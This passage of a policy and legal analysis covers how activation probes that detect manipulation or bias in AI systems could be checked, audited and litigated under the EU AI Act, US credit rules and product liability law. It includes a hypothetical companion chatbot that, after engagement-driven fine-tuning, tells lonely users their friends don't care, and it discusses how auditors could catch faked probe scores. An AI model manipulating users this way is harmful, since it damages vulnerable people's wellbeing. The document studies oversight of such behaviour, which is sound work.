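A regulator could use this record to estimate how often a probe's flags would be right. If false urgency occurred in one conversation in 1,000, the second probe would correctly flag 790 conversations in a million and wrongly flag about 15,000, so 5% of its flags would be right. The figure could be lower for a travel agency's chatbot, because many of its customers face real deadlines.

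## Who must make and check the mapping

The AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to document and explain high-risk systems, and it gives several authorities the power to check. None of these duties expressly requires evidence from activations. The Act also does not require a company to publish an error record like the one for false urgency.

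Few of the Act's documentation duties apply to the chatbots in the manipulation examples. Article 5 bans manipulation by any AI system, but those duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A companion chatbot usually falls outside these categories, so its provider has to obey the ban but does not have to file anything that shows how it checked its compliance.

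### What the AI Act requires, and when

| Provision | What it requires or allows | Applies from | Evidence from activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The provider describes the system's general logic and main design choices | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not required |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | The provider assesses what people need to interpret the output | Same | Not required |
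| Article 13 | The provider makes the system clear enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output | Same | Not required |
| Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee and override it | Same | Not required |
| Article 40 | A system that follows harmonised standards counts as compliant | 2 August 2026 | Depends on the standard |
| Article 43 | The provider assesses the system before sale, or has it assessed | 2 August 2026 | Not required, but some assessors can obtain the model |
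| Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 | Not required |
| Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office may evaluate general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Not required, but the Office can request access |

Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the rules that define high-risk systems start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 40, 43 and 86 already apply on paper, but until the December 2027 rules start, an employer could argue that Article 86 gives a rejected applicant no rights.

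According to the consolidated text that Mahale quotes, point 2(b) requires the provider to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms. The provider of a hiring tool could probably satisfy this by writing that a language model compares each application with the job description and returns a score. That would not show whether race affects the score. Point 2(b) also requires a description of the relevance of the system's "parameters", which is the Act's closest reference to a model's internals. To an engineer, parameters are weights, and nobody could describe the relevance of billions of them one by one. The drafters may have meant input variables such as income and age, which a provider can list without looking at any activations.

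Activations matter if the provider chooses to rely on them. Suppose a lender's staff see a panel beside each credit score that displays "unstable income" based on the model's activations. Under Article 14, staff should be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available, so the provider would have to document the panel and its limits. The provider could avoid that work by leaving the panel out.

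The amendment also limits who can check a mapping for race or health. Providers may use real people's data on such characteristics to correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must not share the data with other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias, so an independent auditor could not repeat the test on the same cases. Synthetic examples avoid this problem, and Karvonen and Marks used them to find their race and gender directions.

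A hiring tool on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, but one meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Once a provider has assessed a system, only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment, unless they alter the system's intended purpose. A provider that planned monthly fine-tuning might therefore never need another assessment, although Duan found that fine-tuning caused large drops in about half of the probe tests.

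### Who checks before a system goes on sale

For most listed uses, including hiring and credit, nobody outside the company checks the system before it goes on sale. The provider compares its own documentation with the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. But providers of biometric systems, such as those that infer emotions from faces, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has adopted instead. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state authorises to assess products. AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

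A notified body examines evidence in stages. It starts with the technical documentation and can obtain the training and test data. If it is not satisfied, it can demand further tests or run its own. It can request the trained model, including its parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons. With the parameters, it could compute activations for any input and test the provider's probe on new cases, but it has no grounds to request them if it finds the documents satisfactory.

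The provider may not have the activations. A bank that builds a credit tool on another company's language model usually reaches that model over the internet and sees only text. The bank is the provider of the credit tool, so it bears the duties. The Act requires the bank and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The agreement could give the bank access to activations or only a test account.

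Under a separate rule, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change the system in this way, so a sentence in the terms of use could be enough to avoid it.

### Unfinished standards

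Harmonised standards could fill in much of what the Act leaves open. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. The presumption begins when the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

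By October 2026 only one standard had got that far, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month. The standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that wrote the standard. A company could follow every clause and keep signed records of each step, but still use a probe that is meant to detect persuasion and detects friendliness instead.

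The drafts that matter more for a concept mapping are unfinished, though the standards were originally due in April 2025. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 35 standards under development. They include a trustworthiness framework, whose first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and another on cybersecurity both went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a January 2027 publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

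A committee that wanted to standardise evidence from activations would have to decide which details to fix. In Mahale's experiment, the combination of what analysts put in place of a connection's value and how they altered the sentences accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the measure of success accounted for only 0.7%. Yet fixing the measure of success did more than fixing any other setting to make the filed statements agree, so a committee that looked only at the circuits would have standardised the wrong setting.

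Lan and colleagues recommend starting with minimal requirements. They cite a reporting standard in biology that lists what researchers must disclose so that others can interpret and repeat experiments on gene activity. An equivalent for probes might require researchers to disclose the labelled cases, the training settings and the effect of changing the probe's direction in the model. A second analyst could then repeat the work, but someone would still have to decide what result is good enough.

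These committees translate the law before any annotator does, so it matters who sits on them and who can follow their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to address how open the process is. During the inquiry, she also questioned the Commission about how inclusive the process is.

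### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate such a model to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. "Other technical means" could plausibly cover activations, though the article does not mention them.

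The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for these models. Instead, it points providers to the Code of Practice and presents it as comparable to a standard, but European Parliament Research notes that only a standard brings the presumption of conformity. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must evaluate them for harmful manipulation, among other things, and in many cases must involve independent evaluators. The Code calls for adequate access to the model but gives the provider a good deal of discretion over what is adequate. A company could evaluate for manipulation with a behavioural study like that of Akbulut and colleagues, without ever training a probe.

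The Code's "harmful manipulation" also only partly overlaps with the ban in Article 5 of the Act. The Code mainly covers influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, while the ban can protect a single customer. A company that tested its model under the Code would still need other evidence that its chatbot complies with the ban.

The Code divides a company's work on risk into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's report on that commitment adds that the people responsible need money, information and computing resources. This suggests that one team should train a manipulation probe and another should vouch for it, and that the second team needs enough computing power to run the model on new cases.

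Supervision is also divided. The July amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can inspect such a company's premises, question its staff, appoint outside auditors, and order the company to explain its system and provide access to it. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

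If a start-up builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model, however, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. If the chatbot manipulates users, the start-up's instructions might have caused it, or the model might have learned it in training. The model's activations could help tell which, but they belong to a company that the national authority does not supervise. When a national authority investigates a high-risk system, the Act lets it ask the AI Office to obtain missing information about the model, but most companion chatbots are not high-risk.

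### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law on credit denials is much older and in one respect stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the real reason is not on the government's sample form, the lender may not tick the closest one instead. Ontology matchers often make this mistake, matching a concept that has no counterpart to the closest one available.

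The official commentary on Regulation B also describes acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can pick different reasons for the same applicant.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
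|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Recent credit applications | 10 | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

The main reason is credit history under the first method and income under the second. This disagreement matters less than the one between Mahale's circuits, because a notice can list several reasons and anyone with the scorecard can check the arithmetic.

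Regulation B does not require evidence from activations, and the lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. But the suggested methods only work if somebody has already named the factors. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and returns a single score, the lender first has to find out which factors affected it. The lender could change one fact at a time and rerun the model, or look for the factors in the activations. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the "main elements of the decision" but does not suggest a method for finding them.

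### What outside auditors can see

Auditors of the most capable models usually see less than a notified body could in principle. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model. METR based its conclusions on these and on the model's behaviour. Most of the probe studies used small open models because anyone can read their activations. The results may not carry over to the closed models that most people use.

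In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have much deeper access. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

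A common scale would help a regulator compare audits, since "independently audited" can now refer to very different kinds of audit. But a level on that scale indicates how thoroughly an auditor verified a claim, and the claim may still be the wrong one to check. An auditor could confirm at the highest level that a probe agrees with its labels in 90% of cases, even if the people who wrote the labels had misread the law.

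### Proving a check without showing the model

Companies often refuse access because a model's weights are valuable and easy to copy. A zero-knowledge proof could let an auditor verify a probe's results without seeing them. The method has four steps:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights and its probe. This works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing, but the company cannot change the contents later.
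2. The auditor sends test cases that the company has not seen before.
3. The company runs the model and returns the probe's score for each case.
4. The company also returns a proof that the committed weights and probe produce those scores. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights, the probe or the activations.

The order matters, because a company that saw the cases first could train its probe on them.

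Proofs for large models are slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, 2,000 test cases would take about 500 hours, or three weeks, on one machine. The auditor could instead have the company commit to all 2,000 scores and then demand proofs for 100 chosen at random, which would take 25 hours. If the company had faked 100 of the scores, the sample would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. If it had faked only 20, the chance would be 36%.

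If the set contained 200 cases of false urgency and the probe missed 42 of them, faking the scores for 20 of those misses would cut its apparent miss rate from 21% to 11%. The auditor should therefore draw a larger share of the sample from cases the probe should flag.

The proof also covers only the committed model. To show that customers get the same model, the company would have to prove that some of its live responses came from it. The proof shows only that the company did the calculation correctly, so a probe meant to detect persuasion would pass even if it detected friendliness instead. To catch that error, the auditor still needs well-chosen cases, such as friendly conversations without any persuasion.

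### Who controls each link

A lawyer can find a wrong label by reading the labelled cases, without access to the model. An auditor needs test cases and either the activations or a proof to find a fault in the detector. An error in the finding may show up only in bank statements, medical records or the user's own account, which the company may never see. The provider of a self-assessed system controls all three links before the system goes on sale, and often nobody else has the material to check them. Publishing most of the labelled cases would be the easiest improvement, because it would disclose nothing about the weights.

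| Link | Who controls it | Who could detect an error | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The provider, guided by the Commission's guidelines and any standard | Lawyers and regulators | The cases, each annotator's vote and the labelling rules |
| Detector | Whoever has the activations: the provider or its model supplier | An auditor, a notified body or the AI Office; for an open model, anyone | Activations or a proof, and new test cases |
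| Detector after an update | The company that updates the model | The provider, if the supplier announces the update | Stored prompts and labelled examples |
| Finding, before sale | The provider, or a notified body where the Act requires one | A supervisory authority | The documentation, the threshold and the error rates |
| Finding, after sale | The AI Office or a national authority, subject to the courts | The company and the people affected | The authority's reasons, and evidence of decisions and harm |

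## Who is liable when the mapping is wrong

Liability in the EU depends heavily on the kind of harm, so a company that controls every link in a concept mapping may still owe nothing to someone its chatbot has harmed. If a companion chatbot manipulates two users, and one develops depression while the other spends all her savings, they have to sue under different laws and prove different things.

A regulator can act more easily because it can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the AI Act's manipulation ban, without having to work out which link failed. Users get none of that money. The Act lets people complain to an authority but gives them no right to compensation.

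### Suing the provider

The user with depression would probably rely on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). EU states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market from that date. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they took every care. Software counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A 1985 directive still covers older products, but a substantially modified product can count as new. A chatbot launched in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

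The claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Damage means death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, harm to property not used solely for work, or the loss of private data. The EU directive's preamble rules out purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination as grounds on their own, so neither the user who spent her savings nor an applicant whom a hiring tool rejected because of race has a claim under the directive. The user could try EU consumer law, which provides compensation for unfair commercial practices, and the applicant could sue the employer under discrimination law.

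A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court also considers whether it failed to do so. The preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example, and a manipulation detector arguably belongs in the same category. But nobody can expect a detector with a published miss rate of 21% to catch every case, so one missed conversation would be weak evidence of a defect, while failure to detect a whole type of manipulation would be much stronger evidence.

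Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The evidence can include documents that the company has to compile for the purpose, such as a table of error rates by technique. It is less clear whether the court can order disclosure of activations, because companies rarely store them and the directive does not settle whether a company must rerun its model to produce them. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which matters if another company runs the model. The claimant could sue that company too, as the maker of a defective component.

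Several presumptions make the claimant's task easier, although the defendant can rebut all of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant withheld evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
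| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. Under the preamble, a claimant can benefit from it without explaining how the system works internally, so she does not need her own probe. She might also use the second presumption by arguing that the manipulation ban is a mandatory safety rule, though courts have not yet decided this.

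The provider cannot reduce its liability by blaming an auditor who missed the problem, and it cannot exclude liability in its terms of use. It remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. It can avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. A provider whose probe missed one form of manipulation would struggle to use this defence, because published research has found that probes for one type of deception often miss others.

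### Suing anyone else

The directive's list of businesses that can be liable does not include auditors, standards bodies or regulators. Deployers usually aren't liable under it either, unless they sell the system under their own name or substantially modify it. A claimant has to pursue these parties under other laws, most of which require proof of fault.

| Defendant | Usual route | What the claimant must prove |
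|---|---|---|
| Provider | Product Liability Directive | Listed damage, a defect and a causal link |
| Deployer | National fault law, consumer law or discrimination law | Carelessness or a breach of the specific law, and the resulting harm |
| Auditor | National fault law | A duty to the claimant, carelessness, and harm that a careful audit would have prevented |
| Standards body | National fault law | The same, although it may never have seen the product |
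| Regulator | Liability of the state or EU | A serious breach of a rule that gives individuals rights, and a direct causal link |

A claimant can also bring a fault claim against the provider. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, allowed this alongside a product liability claim in *Pourvoi n° 22-21.180* (2023), if the fault is distinct from the defect. Keeping a chatbot on sale after learning that it manipulates people might be such a fault.

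Standards bodies rarely lose such cases, but one did in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the private association owed a duty of care to a patient who had contracted HIV from a transfusion. The association had not recommended a screening test that was available at the time, and a jury assigned it 30% of the fault. A committee that omitted tests for closely related concepts from an AI standard might face a similar argument, although the decision does not bind European courts.

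The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made many fault claims easier. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes rules that would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission announced the withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal. The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, because they cannot use that directive's presumptions either.

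### Breast implants and the missing gel

The notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From 2002, PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. Because PIP went into liquidation that month, many patients sued TÜV instead.

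One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany. TÜV had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with notice, and had never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps if evidence suggests that a device breaks the rules. It also held that certification exists to protect patients, but that national law decides whether a careless certifier must compensate them.

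National courts then reached opposite results. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, rejected Schmitt's appeal in June 2017. In 2020 it ruled that patients could not rely on TÜV's contract with PIP. MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) notes that the court did accept that TÜV could be liable outside contract. This did not help the claimants in the end, and TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour.

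In France, a court in Toulon found against TÜV in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) upheld a finding of fault in a related case with more than 8,000 parties. PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, where the records of approved gel were genuine. The court considered the mismatch between gel purchases and implant production an obvious warning sign that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

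French and German judges applied the same EU test but disagreed about whether there had been a warning sign. The German appeal court in Schmitt's case saw no grounds for suspicion, so it considered announced visits sufficient.

An auditor of a concept mapping can make the same kind of comparison. If a labelling manual lists five manipulative techniques and the reference set contains examples of only two, anyone who reads both can see the gap. The comparison with PIP is weaker on what counts as a fault, because PIP committed fraud and a chemist could identify the wrong gel. A provider can follow its approved procedure honestly and still misunderstand "manipulative", and no laboratory test can settle what the word means.

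The French court also limited how far back liability could go. The appeal court had ordered compensation for harm linked to implants certified from April 2001, but the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of damages back. An auditor who overlooks a problem is similarly unlikely to owe anything for harm that occurred before a careful audit could have revealed the problem.

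### An AAA rating for a new investment

TÜV's defenders could say that PIP had deceived it. Standard & Poor's (S&P), a credit rating agency, had no such excuse in *ABN AMRO v Bathurst*, which Australia's Full Federal Court decided in 2014.

In 2006 the bank ABN AMRO created complex notes whose returns depended on the market for insurance against company defaults. S&P gave them its highest rating, AAA. Local Government Financial Services bought the notes and sold some to councils in New South Wales, which lost more than 90% of the money they invested within two years.

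S&P argued that a rating is only an opinion, but the court held that an AAA rating also implies that the agency formed its opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. S&P had instead adopted the bank's 15% figure for market volatility without checking it, and the true figure was much higher. The councils had no contract with S&P, but the agency knew that investors would rely on its rating and could not easily test it themselves. The trial judge had divided responsibility for the councils' losses equally among S&P, the bank and the company that sold the notes.

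An auditor who copies a provider's AUC into a certificate without running the detector on new cases makes much the same mistake. Calling the certificate an opinion might not protect the auditor in a court that followed the Australian reasoning.

A chatbot user's claim would be weaker than the councils' in two ways. The councils bought the notes because of the rating, while most users will never read a certificate. The councils also could not lose more than they had invested, which limited S&P's potential liability, whereas a chatbot may harm an unknown number of people in different ways. A start-up that bought a detector because of its certificate would be closer to the councils' position.

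### A "major" hazard on the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing had to classify the danger from MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor could set off. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

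No court ruled on whether the classification was negligent. In 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. It later accepted liability for compensating the families of people killed in the second crash. A judge dismissed the criminal case in 2025 at the government's request.

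The FAA itself is hard to sue because of a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Varig Airlines*. Relatives of people who died in an aircraft fire argued that the regulator had certified the aircraft without checking it properly. The Court held that a regulator's decision to rely on spot checks of a manufacturer's work is a policy choice about limited resources, for which people cannot claim damages. Injured people have little more recourse against regulators under EU law. In Schmitt's case, the Court of Justice cited its earlier ruling that a duty to supervise does not necessarily give injured people rights against the supervisor.

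Boeing's classification depended on an untested assumption about what people would do. A provider makes a similar assumption if it accepts a detector's high miss rate because human reviewers will catch what it misses. An auditor should test the detector and the reviewers together, with as many false alarms as the reviewers would face at work.

The comparison fails in two ways. Most AI providers that assess themselves do so in their own name, without exercising a regulator's powers. Also, a crash is obvious and leads to a public investigation, while people manipulated by a chatbot may never find out.

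### Four ways to allocate the cost

Strict provider liability makes the provider pay whether or not it was careless. The provider earns the revenue, and it is well placed to prevent mistakes because it chooses the labels, the threshold and usually the detector. Victims also don't have to find out which link failed. The Product Liability Directive already imposes strict liability for personal injury. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a broader liability act in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the Act does not provide compensation. A better objection is that strict liability does little for victims when the provider has no money, as PIP's patients discovered.

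Auditor liability gives victims a second party to sue and counteracts the auditor's incentive to please the client who pays the fee. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), for example, the Cour de cassation criticised TÜV's subcontractor for playing down problems and growing steadily closer to PIP. But an audit fee is small compared with the harm a widely used chatbot could cause, and auditors who face unlimited claims may refuse the work or certify only trivial statements. Capping their liability and limiting it to carelessness would reduce this risk at the victims' expense.

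A safe harbour protects companies that obtain a certificate. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI. In an early version, certification gave developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Supporters can argue that this rewards companies for submitting to outside checks and gives them clearer rules than a jury's view of reasonable care. But if a certifier misunderstands a concept, every developer it certifies is protected for the same mistake. Certifiers that compete for clients may also become lenient. The Product Liability Directive would prevent EU states from adopting such a defence for the injuries it covers, because it forbids weaker national rules.

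Compulsory insurance provides money to pay victims, and an insurer that charges more for untested detectors gives companies a reason to test them. But insurers have little experience with such claims, and one faulty update could harm thousands of customers at once. Policies also have exclusions. PIP's policy covered only damage in France and its overseas territories, and Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* that the Court of Justice found no unlawful discrimination in that limit. A policy for an AI system could similarly exclude any form of manipulation that the detector's certificate does not mention.

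### A certified detector that misses isolation

Suppose a start-up launches a companion chatbot in the EU in 2027. An auditor certifies that its detector "identifies manipulative techniques". The detector's reference set contains appeals to guilt and false urgency, but no attempts to isolate users from their friends. The start-up then fine-tunes the chatbot on the conversations that users continued longest, and it learns to tell lonely users that their friends don't really care about them. The detector flags 1.5% of these conversations, the same rate as for harmless ones. Before anyone notices, 500 users develop medically recognised conditions, with damages of €20,000 each, or €10 million. Another 3,000 users are not ill but have each spent €400 on extra features.

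One of the 500 sues the start-up. She has a diagnosis and her transcripts, and the court orders the start-up to disclose its reference set. The start-up replies that its detector flagged none of her conversations. Suppose the court already thinks it 60% likely that a given conversation was manipulative. Because the detector flags isolation no more often than harmless talk, its silence leaves that figure at 60%. If the alleged technique were false urgency, which the detector misses 21% of the time, the figure would fall to

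0.6 × 0.21 / (0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.985) ≈ 0.24.

Error rates for each technique therefore determine whether the start-up's evidence has any value. She would probably win, especially since the law doesn't require her to explain the model's internals. The company that supplied the original language model has a good defence if the start-up's fine-tuning caused the behaviour.

Her case against the auditor is stronger if the labelling manual listed isolation as a manipulative technique, because the auditor could then have noticed that the reference set had no examples of it, just as TÜV could have noticed the missing gel. Carelessness would be harder to prove if neither the manual nor the official guidelines mentioned isolation. If the auditor followed a standard that required only an overall AUC, that would help it show reasonable care, but it probably would not protect the start-up, because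 the directive excuses only defects that result from complying with legal requirements.

Suppose the start-up has only €4 million, and the auditor was careless and has no assets beyond its €3 million of insurance. The table shows what the 500 injured users would receive under each proposal.

| Rule | Total paid | Share of damages |
|---|---|---|
| Only the provider is liable | €4 million | 40% |
| The provider and the careless auditor are both liable for the full amount | €7 million | 70% |
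| The certificate is a complete defence, and the auditor is not liable | €0 | 0% |
| The provider is liable and must carry €10 million of insurance that covers this harm | €10 million | 100% |

Insurance works best in this case, but only because the policy covers isolation. A narrower safe harbour could protect the provider only for techniques that the certificate lists as tested. The start-up would then have no protection, and the injured users would receive at least the €4 million. This rule would also encourage companies to test more techniques, though they would have to prove that each test was adequate.

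Liability also affects whether anyone looks for the gap. Suppose that testing for isolation costs the auditor €30,000 and has a 2% chance of preventing the €10 million in harm. The test is then worth €200,000 to the users. An auditor who faces no liability has no financial reason to run it unless the client pays. If the auditor would owe €3 million for the harm, running the test saves them an expected €60,000. But if their insurer would pay the €3 million, this incentive disappears unless the premium depends on what the auditor tests.

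None of this helps the 3,000 users who lost only money. Their combined loss is €1.2 million, but few people would hire a lawyer over €400, so a consumer organisation would probably have to bring a joint action. The organisation would have to prove an unfair commercial practice without the directive's presumptions or right to evidence.
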